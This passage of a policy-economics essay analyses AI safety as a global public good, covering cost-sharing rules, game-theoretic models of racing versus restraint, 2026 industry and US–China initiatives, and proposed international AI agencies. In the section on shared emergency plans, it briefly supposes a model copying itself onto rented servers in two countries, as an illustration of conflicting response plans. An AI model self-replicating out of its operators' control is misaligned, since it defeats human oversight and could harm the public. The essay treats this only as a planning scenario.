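Moving money between contributors may not help either. Sandler's finding that such transfers leave the supply of a summation good unchanged goes back to Warr (1983), whose paper is titled *The private provision of a public good is independent of the distribution of income*. Suppose each of four states buys 5 units, and one gives another 40, the price of two units. If the giver now buys 3 units and the recipient 7, the total is still 20, and both have as much left for other purposes as before. Neither wanted to change its choice before the transfer, so neither has a reason to depart from this outcome.

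This neutrality result assumes that both states contribute before and after the transfer, that they produce at the same cost, and that they care only about the total. A government that wants credit for its own programme will not cut it by the full amount, so offsetting is probably partial in practice.

Neutrality also applies to joint agencies. If an agency collects 40 from each of the four states and buys 8 units, each state can cut its own programme by 2 units, which leaves the total at 20. The agency raises the total only if its budget buys more than the members would have bought without it, or if members promise not to cut their national programmes.

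### Raising the total

Assessed dues are payments that an organisation sets for each member by formula and that members are legally required to pay. In the example, dues of 175 from each state would buy the best total of 35 units. Each state would still prefer the others to pay, so states need a reason to join and keep paying.

A minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only when enough states have joined, can supply the first of these. If the clause requires all four, a state that stays out gets 500 instead of 613. But the threat to abandon the treaty is weak, because the other three would get 556 each by going ahead without that state and might drop the clause. The threat is more credible with a minimum of three. If one of the three left, the remaining two would get only 450 each by continuing, so they would prefer to give up the treaty. A treaty with three members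 would supply 33⅓ units, 95 per cent of the best total, even with one state free riding.

Matching contributions lower the price of a unit for the states whose purchases are matched. Suppose one state promises to add a quarter of a unit for every unit the others buy. The others then pay 16 for each unit added to the total, so they keep buying until the benefit of another unit, 40 − X, falls to 16, which happens at 24 units. They buy 19.2 of these, and the matching state adds 4.8. The matching state gains 576 and each of the others gains 544, compared with 500 each if they acted separately. A more generous match would help the others more but could hurt the state offering it. Matching one for one, for example, would raise the total to 30 but leave that state with only 450.

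*Global public goods and unilateral matching mechanisms*, by Buchholz and Liu, shows more generally that one-sided matching can leave every party better off if the matching state can commit to its promise. Once the others have contributed, the state would want to break that promise. In the example, it would add only 0.8 of a unit, enough to bring the total to 20. It could make the promise believable by paying a deposit into a common fund beforehand.

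### Which AI components add up

Evaluation work adds up if testers divide it. Suppose 100 tests are worth running and five AI safety institutes can run 20 each. If they divide the list, they cover all 100. If each picks its tests at random, they cover about 67 on average, and if they all pick the 20 most obvious tests, they cover 20. Dividing the list could add as much coverage as several new institutes, which is one argument for joint testing.

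Some repetition is still useful. If each test misses 20 per cent of the dangers it looks for, a first run finds 80 per cent and an independent second run finds another 16 per cent. Repeating a test is therefore better than running a new one only if the repeated test looks for a danger more than five times as important as the one the new test looks for.

Incident data can be worth more pooled than kept separate. Suppose a rare failure occurs once in a million uses of an AI system, five countries each record 200,000 uses, and analysts need two reports to recognise a pattern. The chance that a given country gets at least two reports is under 2 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the five does is about 8 per cent. If all five put their reports in one database, the chance is 26 per cent. This benefit depends on countries agreeing to share data in a common format. Duplicates can also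 distort the count, for example when ten news outlets report the same event.

In scientific risk assessment, reading and checking evidence is a summation task because no single group can cover every language and field. Writing the final synthesis is closer to a better-shot task, since readers can all use the best one and a second summary of the same studies adds little.

Many AI systems depend on the same free programs, so each fix removes a flaw for everyone who installs it. Whether safety is the sum of these fixes depends on the attacker. If an attacker finds one flaw at random, each repair steadily lowers their chance of success. A determined attacker examines many flaws and needs only one that is still open.

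| Flaws repaired, out of 100 | Chance that an attacker who examines one finds it open | Chance that an attacker who examines ten finds at least one open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 90 | 10% | 67% |
| 99 | 1% | 10% |

The first 50 repairs do almost nothing to stop the determined attacker, but the last few help a great deal. Contributors should therefore finish repairing one important program before starting on the next.

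Large contributors can also turn a simple sum into a weighted one. A government that hosts leading developers may be able to test models before release, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will see failures that a small one never meets. Suppose one of the four states gets 1.5 units of useful testing for the price of one. A useful unit costs it 13⅓ instead of 20, so it keeps testing until the total reaches 26⅔. The next unit is then worth only 13⅓ to each of the others, who would still have to pay 20, so they stop contributing. The component now behaves much like a best-shot one, with a single supplier. The others can raise the total further most cheaply by paying that state to do more. They may still prefer to run some tests themselves, because a state that hosts the developers has an interest in the results.

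### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the main existing example of a shared scientific assessment of AI. It surveys the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers can reduce those risks. It grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The independent experts had full discretion over the content.

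Governments do not pay set dues for this work. The UK's AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, so Britain pays for it, while other governments contribute mainly by nominating experts. This arrangement avoids a negotiation over shares, and the work is cheap enough for one willing state to support. But the arrangement also makes the report depend on one government's continued interest. If a second government offered money towards the secretariat, Britain could cut its own spending by the same amount, and the report would be no better. New contributors would add more by paying for work the secretariat does not do, such as gathering evidence in countries and languages that the report covers thinly. The UN's scientific panel on AI could duplicate the report or fill such gaps, depending on how the two divide the subject.

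### Three ways to divide the cost

States can divide a common cost by ability to pay, by benefit received or by responsibility for the risk. Ability to pay is the easiest to measure, because governments already publish national income. Charging by benefit keeps every member better off as long as the total benefit exceeds the cost, but states have a reason to understate what they gain. Charging by responsibility puts the cost on the states that create the risk, but they may refuse to join.

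The UN divides its regular budget mainly by ability to pay. The General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets the shares for 2025 to 2027. The calculation starts with national income, averaged over periods of three and six years, then makes allowances for debt and for low income per person. No member pays less than 0.001 per cent, the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 per cent, and no member pays more than 22 per cent. This ceiling departs from ability to pay, and only the United States pays that share.

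Peacekeeping uses a different scale, which is a closer precedent for AI because it charges some states more for their special position. The United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024) lists the shares. Most rich countries pay their regular rate, most developing countries pay a fifth of theirs, and the least developed pay a tenth. The five permanent members of the Security Council, each of which can veto a mission, make up the difference. Together they pay 61.7 per cent of the peacekeeping budget in 2026, against 51.9 per cent of the regular budget. The last column below applies the 2026 shares to the $5.1 billion peacekeeping budget that the United Nations approved for 2026/27.

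| State | Share of regular budget | Share of peacekeeping, 2026 | Approximate peacekeeping bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | 26.137% | $1,333 million |
| China | 20.004% | 23.766% | $1,212 million |
| Germany | 5.692% | 5.692% | $290 million |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | 4.742% | $242 million |
| India | 1.106% | 0.221% | $11 million |
| Bangladesh | 0.010% | 0.001% | $51,000 |

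Germany pays a larger share of the UN's regular budget than Britain does, but it pays no peacekeeping surcharge because it has no permanent seat on the Security Council. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods describes a tension in this design. The permanent members decide which missions to support, and paying most of the cost helps to justify that power. The more of the cost they pass to other states, the more those states will press for a say in the decisions.

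### Dues that members do not pay

A legal duty to pay has not been enough to make states pay the UN in full and on time. In September 2026 the United States owed the UN about $5 billion, including about $3 billion for peacekeeping, according to *ONU confirma que China pagó su deuda* (Mosquera, 2026). A payment of $850 million was in process, and China had just finished paying its regular dues for the year. Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) blames the UN's cash shortage mostly on American withholding and late Chinese payments. One long-standing cause is that the United States caps its own peacekeeping payments (Better World Campaign, *UN Budget, Explained*, 2025). The Better World Campaign, an advocacy group, reports that American cuts in 2025 forced the UN to reduce its 2025–26 peacekeeping budget by 15 per cent and its troops by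 25 per cent.

An accounting rule made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent money to its members at the end of each budget period, even when it was unspent because members had never paid it. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly agreed to suspend this practice for a four-year trial. Without the change, the UN would have returned $420 million from its regular budget in January 2027, its controller said in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

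An AI testing fund could avoid some of these problems. It could collect each year's dues before that year's work begins, refund only cash it has received, and keep a reserve at least as large as its biggest member's annual payment. It could also give detailed results only to members that have paid, which would give states a private reason to pay. Warnings about dangerous systems should still go to everyone, because withholding them would be reckless.

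### Does sharing the burden weaken responsibility?

Blomquist and colleagues raise the objection that calling AI safety a global public good could dilute accountability. People often hold leading developers and their host states responsible for safety, which gives those actors a clear moral reason to act. If everyone shares the duty, each actor can neglect it more easily. Blomquist and colleagues also note a criticism from climate politics that treaties can impose the same duties on countries that contributed unequally to a problem. Developing countries may then see safety requirements as limits on their growth, imposed by the states that caused the danger.

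Setting dues according to responsibility can answer part of this objection. Climate negotiators adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states have duties but not the same ones. A testing fund could apply this principle by charging more to states whose companies build the most dangerous systems, much as states with a veto pay higher rates for UN peacekeeping.

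Dues alone are not enough, because a developer could treat its payment as a substitute for being careful. Dues should therefore pay only for common work, such as testing and incident databases, and each developer should still have to guard its own models at its own expense. Blomquist and colleagues warn against spending time on international agreements for work that individual organisations can do effectively. Charging the leading states more may also strengthen their claim to control the programme, as it has in peacekeeping, so the treaty would have to settle voting rights separately from dues.

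### One budget under three rules

Suppose four invented states share an evaluation budget of $100 million a year. The programme tests every model above a set level of danger.

| State | National income | People using AI systems | Models above the danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 trillion | 250 million | 8 |
| B | $3 trillion | 150 million | 0 |
| C | $1.5 trillion | 200 million | 2 |
| D | $0.5 trillion | 400 million | 0 |

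The ability rule divides the budget by national income, the benefit rule by number of users, and the responsibility rule by number of dangerous models. The last column divides half the budget by income and the other half by number of dangerous models.

| State | Ability | Benefit | Responsibility | Half ability, half responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50m | $25m | $80m | $65m |
| B | $30m | $15m | $0 | $15m |
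| C | $15m | $20m | $20m | $17.5m |
| D | $5m | $40m | $0 | $2.5m |

The benefit rule is hardest on state D, which has the most users and the least money. State D would pay 16 times as much as state A as a fraction of national income. The responsibility rule charges state B nothing, even though B is rich and gains from the tests.

States must also be willing to accept the rule. Suppose the programme is worth 30 cents a year for each user, or $75 million to A, $45 million to B, $60 million to C and $120 million to D. Under the responsibility rule, A would pay $80 million for a benefit of $75 million, so it would stay out, leaving its eight models outside the programme. The other rules leave every state better off. The mixed rule comes within about $10 million of charging A as much for its models as it can without driving A away.

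The responsibility rule also gives states less reason to limit dangerous models than it seems to. If A added a ninth model, its share would rise from eight-tenths to nine-elevenths, but its bill would rise by only about $1.8 million, because the budget is fixed and C's share would fall. A fixed fee of $10 million per model would give A a much stronger reason not to add one. The fund could collect the fee from the developer instead of A's taxpayers. A developer that moved to state B would still owe the same amount.

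## Restraint and common standards: two needs outside the three types

Two of Barrett's types, mutual restraint and coordination, depend less on how contributions combine than on what a contributor gains by acting differently from the others. In AI safety, mutual restraint covers promises not to build or release certain systems, and coordination covers common formats and, in part, emergency plans.

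### Why restraint differs from a weakest-link effort

Restraint differs from a weakest-link effort because a state may gain by falling short. In the earlier weakest-link example with two identical states, a state that gave nothing while the other gave 4 units would cut its own gain from 4 to 0. With restraint, a state that secretly builds what others have promised not to build may gain a lead over them, and their promise makes that lead possible.

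Restraint is also harder to check than the isolation of a test machine, which an inspector can see. To confirm that a state has not trained a forbidden system, the inspector has to rule out every place where it could have done so. A state that has held back for years can still start training one at any time.

### When racing always pays

Suppose two states, A and B, can each restrain their AI development or race. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

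| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Better information would not help, because A would race even if it knew that B was restraining.

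An institution therefore has to change the payoffs. A penalty above 1 for racing would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side does. If inspectors catch only a quarter of violations, the penalty has to be above 4. Better verification allows a smaller penalty, but verification without a penalty leaves the payoffs unchanged.

Between two states, the penalty can be the end of cooperation. Suppose that they face this choice every year, and that each restrains until it discovers that the other has raced, then races for good. A cheat gets 4 a year instead of 3 until the other finds out, and 1 a year afterwards. If next year's payoff is worth d times this year's and discovery takes k years, the promise holds when

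dᵏ ≥ ⅓

If cheating is discovered after one year, d has to be at least 0.33. If it is discovered after five years, d has to be at least 0.80, so only fairly patient states would keep the promise. Both thresholds hold only if a few years' head start gives no lasting advantage. If it does, retaliation comes too late.

### When the racer shares the danger

Now suppose that a state racing alone risks a disaster that would hit it too, which lowers its payoff from 4 to 2.

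| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, since 3 is more than 2, while racing is still the best reply to racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and the states need no penalty to keep to mutual restraint. Each does need confidence that the other will restrain itself, so game theorists call this an assurance game. A state should restrain itself if it thinks the probability that the other will do the same is above one-half. The danger would probably also make a joint race worse. If the payoff from a joint race fell from 1 to 0.5, that threshold would drop to one-third, and if the payoff fell below 0, restraint would be the better choice whatever the other state did.

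Promises alone give little assurance. Even a state that intends to race would promise restraint, because it gets 2 instead of 1 if the other restrains. Each state therefore needs evidence of what the other is doing, such as access for outside evaluators or notice of large training runs. This evidence only has to make each state confident enough in the other's restraint that restraint is its own better choice. It does not have to prove a violation, as it would if a penalty depended on it.

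The two governments may also disagree about which table describes their situation. If A thinks disaster is unlikely, it will race, and B will race too because it expects A to, even though it fears disaster. Convincing A that the danger is real could then do more than inspections would, so a shared scientific assessment could also help with restraint.

### When rivals can sustain a slower pace

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, examine when two competing firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety level, which stands for the state of alignment research or of institutions' readiness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the safety level. Above it, both firms face a risk of disaster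 that does not shrink as the gap grows, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. If a firm's ability is A and its rival's is B, its profits at any moment are

e^(αA − βB), where α is greater than β

A firm's profits therefore grow with its own ability and fall with its rival's. Pacing means rising exactly as fast as the safety level.

The outcome depends on the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes once ability has passed the safety level. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs:

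- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. Both gain more from faster growth than they lose from the danger.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. A leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always raced.

The first range resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that the firms may also prefer joint racing to joint pacing. The middle range is close to the assurance game, where a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard, equivalent to a constant 0.9, falls between them. If a firm with a small lead expects its rival to pace after catching up, it does best to slow down and wait. If it expects the rival to race regardless, it does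 better to race at once, which is worth 0.3448 per unit of its present profits, than to slow down until the rival catches up and then race again, which is worth 0.3396.

Pacing requires the leader to give up its lead, because the firm that is behind races until it draws level. The leader will not do this if ability is already far beyond the safety level, because it would lose too much by waiting and existing systems would stay dangerous during the pause. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all make pacing easier to sustain, but a race is still possible even when safety progress is close to the maximum speed of development.

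Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, the lag L, until it releases its model. A firm can use that time to build a lead. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard h, pacing is worth 0.4 per unit of present profits, while cheating is worth

(1 − e^(−(1.5 + h)L)) ÷ (1.5 + h) + e^(−(1.5 + h)L) ÷ (2 + h)

The first term covers the time before the rival notices, and the second covers the race that follows. Setting the whole expression equal to 0.4 gives the longest lag at which pacing holds.

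| Hazard above the safety level | Chance of disaster in one unit of time | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | None, because pacing always fails |
| 0.6 | 45% | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 70% | Any |

A unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of ability. That gain would multiply its profits by about seven if its rival made no progress. If it took five years, the two lags would be about five months and three years. Faster detection matters most in the middle range, where it makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because it is still an equilibrium for both firms to race at every lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through evaluators such as METR inside the company.

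The numbers are only illustrative. The model counts only the firms' lost profits from a disaster, so firms that also cared about harm to others would find pacing easier. But it has only two firms, and both know how dangerous each level of ability is. In the climate experiments that Mengesha cites, cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, which suggests that real developers would find pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

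### Calls to slow down in 2026

Fudenberg and Koh report that 1,386 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. The letter did not bind anyone or set up any checks, but the tools it requested would presumably include ways to verify pacing.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk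 of xAI among the supporters. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Embedded evaluators can verify what a company is doing, which addresses the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They would help sustain restraint only if they could tell rivals what they found, or at least whether the company had kept within an agreed limit. The companies would also have to agree on a limit, which is the second of Amodei's steps. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies' profits. An agreed speed limit is more open to that suspicion than an evaluator is.

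On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditor is also a means of verification, but it checks a company's controls, not how fast it develops AI. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment at most. The accord may be enough if companies want to restrain themselves and only doubt that the others will. It would not restrain a company that gains by racing whatever the others do.

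### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to slow its development. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Five days later, the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day, but the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, reported that the channel had no start date and that the governments had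 not settled which incidents would justify using it or what they would share.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump called minimal safeguards positive but said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported. The next day, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. He did not mention a start date for the incident channel or any exchange of testing methods in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents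 were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The military understanding is a promise of restraint and the most specific result of the talks by late November, but it includes no way to verify compliance. The US broadcaster VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that it appeared in no written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still had to decide which operations count as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. If speed wins battles, each side gains by leaving the human out, so the promise needs penalties. Each side needs only assurance that the other is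 complying if both mainly fear that a machine will start a war nobody wants, but that would still be difficult to provide because outsiders cannot see whether a person approved an attack.

The talks also leave out what the leader would have to give up in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Such controls could make pacing easier or harder. A long lead gives American companies time to work on safety without losing first place, but in the model, a slower follower makes waiting less attractive to the leader.

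### Common standards

Common standards, meaning shared formats, units and definitions, need much less than restraint does. Suppose 20 developers could adopt one format for reporting test results. The format is worth 1 to each user for every other developer that uses it, and switching to it has a one-time cost of 6. A developer that switches alone loses 6. If eight switch together, each has seven partners and gains 7 − 6 = 1. The ninth gains 2, and each later one gains more. No developer that has switched wants to go back, because it would lose all its partners.

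The institution therefore needs to get the first eight developers to switch on the same date, and after that it hardly needs to enforce anything. It could convene them, write a draft and pay part of the switching cost. If it paid 3 to each early adopter, five developers switching together would be enough for all of them to gain.

Rival standards are the main danger. Suppose eight developers use one format, eight use another, and each partner sharing a developer's format is worth 1 to it. A developer that stays has seven partners, for a benefit of 7. One that changes sides gets eight, but a switching cost of 6 leaves it with only 2. Neither group will move, although all 16 would be better off with a single format if they shared the switching cost. A public body should bring in the major AI powers before competing formats become established, or pay for tools that translate between them.

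### Shared emergency plans

Emergency plans are partly a coordination good because separate plans can conflict. If a model copies itself onto rented servers in two countries, one country might plan to switch the servers off at once while the other plans to watch them to trace further copies. Either plan might work if both countries followed it, but together the plans could destroy the evidence in one country while copies spread from the other. According to Mengesha, companies and governments that each prepare the best response for themselves may duplicate work, adopt incompatible procedures or leave gaps.

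Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans in a standard form, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps before a crisis. It could publish the scenarios while keeping the plans confidential. Mengesha thinks this openness may be enough to improve coordination substantially, even without a legal commitment.

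Sharing a plan takes little effort, but keeping staff and equipment on standby invites free riding, which coordination does not solve. Mengesha therefore adds incentives that a pure coordination good would not need. A company with a good plan could receive lighter regulation, public computing power or government contracts, and a company could post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. Conditional plans can also work against safety by letting a company join a race once another starts one. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them.

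The US–China incident channel raises the same practical questions. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff. The threshold is a coordination good, because a warning is useful only if both sides understand it the same way, but company reporting is not, because companies have reasons to stay silent. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the September agreement, warned that support from leaders would produce "a channel rather than a process" unless there were agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds.

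Scientists had already proposed a broader arrangement in September 2024, when a group including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Venice and signed the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. It called for an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of emergency measures, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires (levels of danger that set off an agreed response). Experts and authorities would also prepare incident reporting and contingency plans.

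The signatories' proposal combines two types of good. Registration forms, reporting formats and contingency plans mostly need wide adoption. A tripwire that requires a developer to stop is a promise of restraint, and the developer closest to crossing it may have the most to gain by carrying on. To allow for this, the signatories suggested that the body could later adopt verification methods, backed by penalties such as loss of market access. States could agree on the forms and plans without waiting for a deal on the agencies that would verify restraint.

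## How well proposed international AI agencies fit

Researchers and officials have proposed many international bodies for AI since 2023, and China has led the founding of one. Whether such a body would make AI safer depends on how well its membership and powers suit the part of AI safety it serves.

### A checklist

Five questions cover what matters most about a proposed body:

1. Component: which part of AI safety would it supply?
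2. Contributors: would the states and companies whose efforts matter most join?
3. Money: who pays, and for what?
4. Information: what can the body find out?
5. Power: what can it do to a contributor that falls short?

The right answers differ by type.

| Type | Who has to join | What money pays for | What the body has to see | Power it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | Every holder of a dangerous system | Help for those who lack the means | The lowest contribution | A penalty larger than the gain from falling short |
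| Best-shot | A few strong contributors | One large effort or several separate ones | Leading models | A way to hold funders to their pledges |
| Summation | Enough states to cover most of the cost | Common work | Who has done what | A way to collect dues |
| Mutual restraint | Everyone able to build advanced systems | Verification | Hidden development | A penalty, or only assurance if racers share the danger |
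| Coordination | Enough users to draw in the rest | Drafting and switching | Very little | Almost none |

A proposed agency's weakness on one criterion can outweigh its strengths on four others. For example, an agency with a large budget and strict inspectors would do little to secure model weights if the least careful holder of those weights stayed outside it.

### Assessing the evidence

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho and colleagues proposed three bodies besides their AI Safety Project. One, the Commission on Frontier AI, would bring experts together to agree on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how governments could manage them. Its main model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments.

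Like the International AI Safety Report, the Commission would mostly serve summation and better-shot tasks, and it needs no power over anyone. Its difficulty is a lack of research to draw on. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, while there was little research on the risks of advanced AI when they wrote. They suggest that the Commission could hold workshops and publish research agendas to encourage more of it.

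Politics is also a problem for scientific panels. Governments approve the IPCC's key documents line by line, which gives the findings authority but lets the most reluctant government contest every sentence. This partly turns a better-shot task into a weakest-link one. The IPCC limits the problem by requiring every amendment to agree with the underlying scientific report. AI has no comparable body of settled science to check amendments against, and Ho and colleagues conclude that smaller, less formal panels may cope better with the pace of change.

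The UN has since created something close to the Commission. In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 set the terms for two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity rather than for their governments. It published a preliminary report in July 2026, in which it commits to weighing the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. The Dialogue, in which governments discuss AI policy, held its first session the same month.

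Neither the UN Panel nor the UN Dialogue can make binding law, as Magliveras, a professor of international law, points out in a 2026 internationallaw.blog article on China's new organisation. This doesn't matter much for the Panel, because a scientific assessment works by persuading people. The Panel's weakness is that it synthesises existing research, so it depends on what companies choose to publish. The Dialogue could help governments agree on shared terms and reporting formats, which are coordination goods, but it could not enforce restraint. The resolution also confines both bodies to non-military AI.

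### Standards and certification

The second proposal, the Advanced AI Governance Organisation, would set safety standards, help states adopt them and perhaps check that they comply. Ho and colleagues give it two objectives of different types. Making national rules compatible, so that companies can sell across borders, is mainly a coordination problem. Stopping states from undercutting one another's safety rules is a weakest-link problem. An organisation that did only the first would need little power, and its success would not be evidence that it could do the second.

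An international AI agency could carry out monitoring in several ways. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The agency could instead examine how well each government regulates its own companies, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does with airlines. The most intrusive option would be to send inspectors to large data centres. It would be harder to get states to agree to more intrusive options.

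They recommend that the organisation concentrate on advanced systems that pose global risks, because billions of people already use AI and no agency could supervise all of that use. They also suggest that a small group of leading states might have to deal with urgent risks first, because standards bodies with many members work slowly, though other states may then be less willing to adopt rules they did not help to write. They mention financial and technical help as a reason for states to take part, but do not say who would pay for it.

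*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a way to enforce international AI standards through trade. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, not individual companies or projects. A state would be certified if its regulation met the international standard. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them.

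This design fits safeguards against misuse well, because a state that attracts developers with lax rules would lose foreign customers. How well the penalty works depends on how many states impose it. Suppose a state earns 10 a year from lax rules and 30 a year from selling AI products abroad. If certified states make up more than a third of its foreign market, it loses more than 10 a year by staying uncertified, so it will seek certification. A state that earns the same from lax rules but only 8 a year abroad would stay out even if every other country joined. The United States and China, with their large home markets, are closer to the second case.

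The import ban also requires information that customs officers lack. They can see whether a car has seat belts, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes. A narrower ban on AI services and chips would be easier to enforce. A few countries control most of the supply of advanced chips, so a small group could impose the chip ban, though a state that already had enough chips could ignore it for some years.

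### Spreading access to AI

The Frontier AI Collaborative, the third proposal, would acquire or develop advanced AI and make it available to societies that companies serve poorly. Ho and colleagues compare it to Gavi, a partnership that pays for vaccines in poor countries and negotiates bulk contracts with manufacturers. The Collaborative could likewise contract with AI developers and set prices poorer users could afford.

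Most of this is development policy, and the Collaborative could exclude non-members from the benefits. That makes the benefits indirectly useful for safety. Ho and colleagues suggest offering access in return for accepting stricter rules, which would give states a private reason to join an agreement they might otherwise leave to others. The Collaborative could also use its systems to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure, which would help protect people against misuse of models that are already public.

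An international agency that broadens access to advanced AI could spread danger along with benefits, because the most useful systems may also be the most dangerous. Each additional user or partner gives someone another opportunity to steal or imitate a model, so broader access would add possible weakest links. Ho and colleagues also doubt that access alone would do much for poorer countries, which may lack the education, infrastructure and local businesses to use it. A safer version of the agency would offer a controlled service without handing over the model weights.

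### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Five more, including Iran and Viet Nam, signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). By early November, China's legislature had ratified the agreement and there were 38 founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post that relays a foreign ministry briefing. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reported that the agreement would enter into force on 26 November 2026, though that may be only the date of Russia's acceptance.

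The agreement's purposes include widening access to AI and addressing its risks together. The functions that Magliveras lists include matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, building skills, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development. None involves inspecting or punishing members. A proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, called for a stronger WAICO with authority to harmonise and monitor safety standards, but the agreement that states signed is much weaker.

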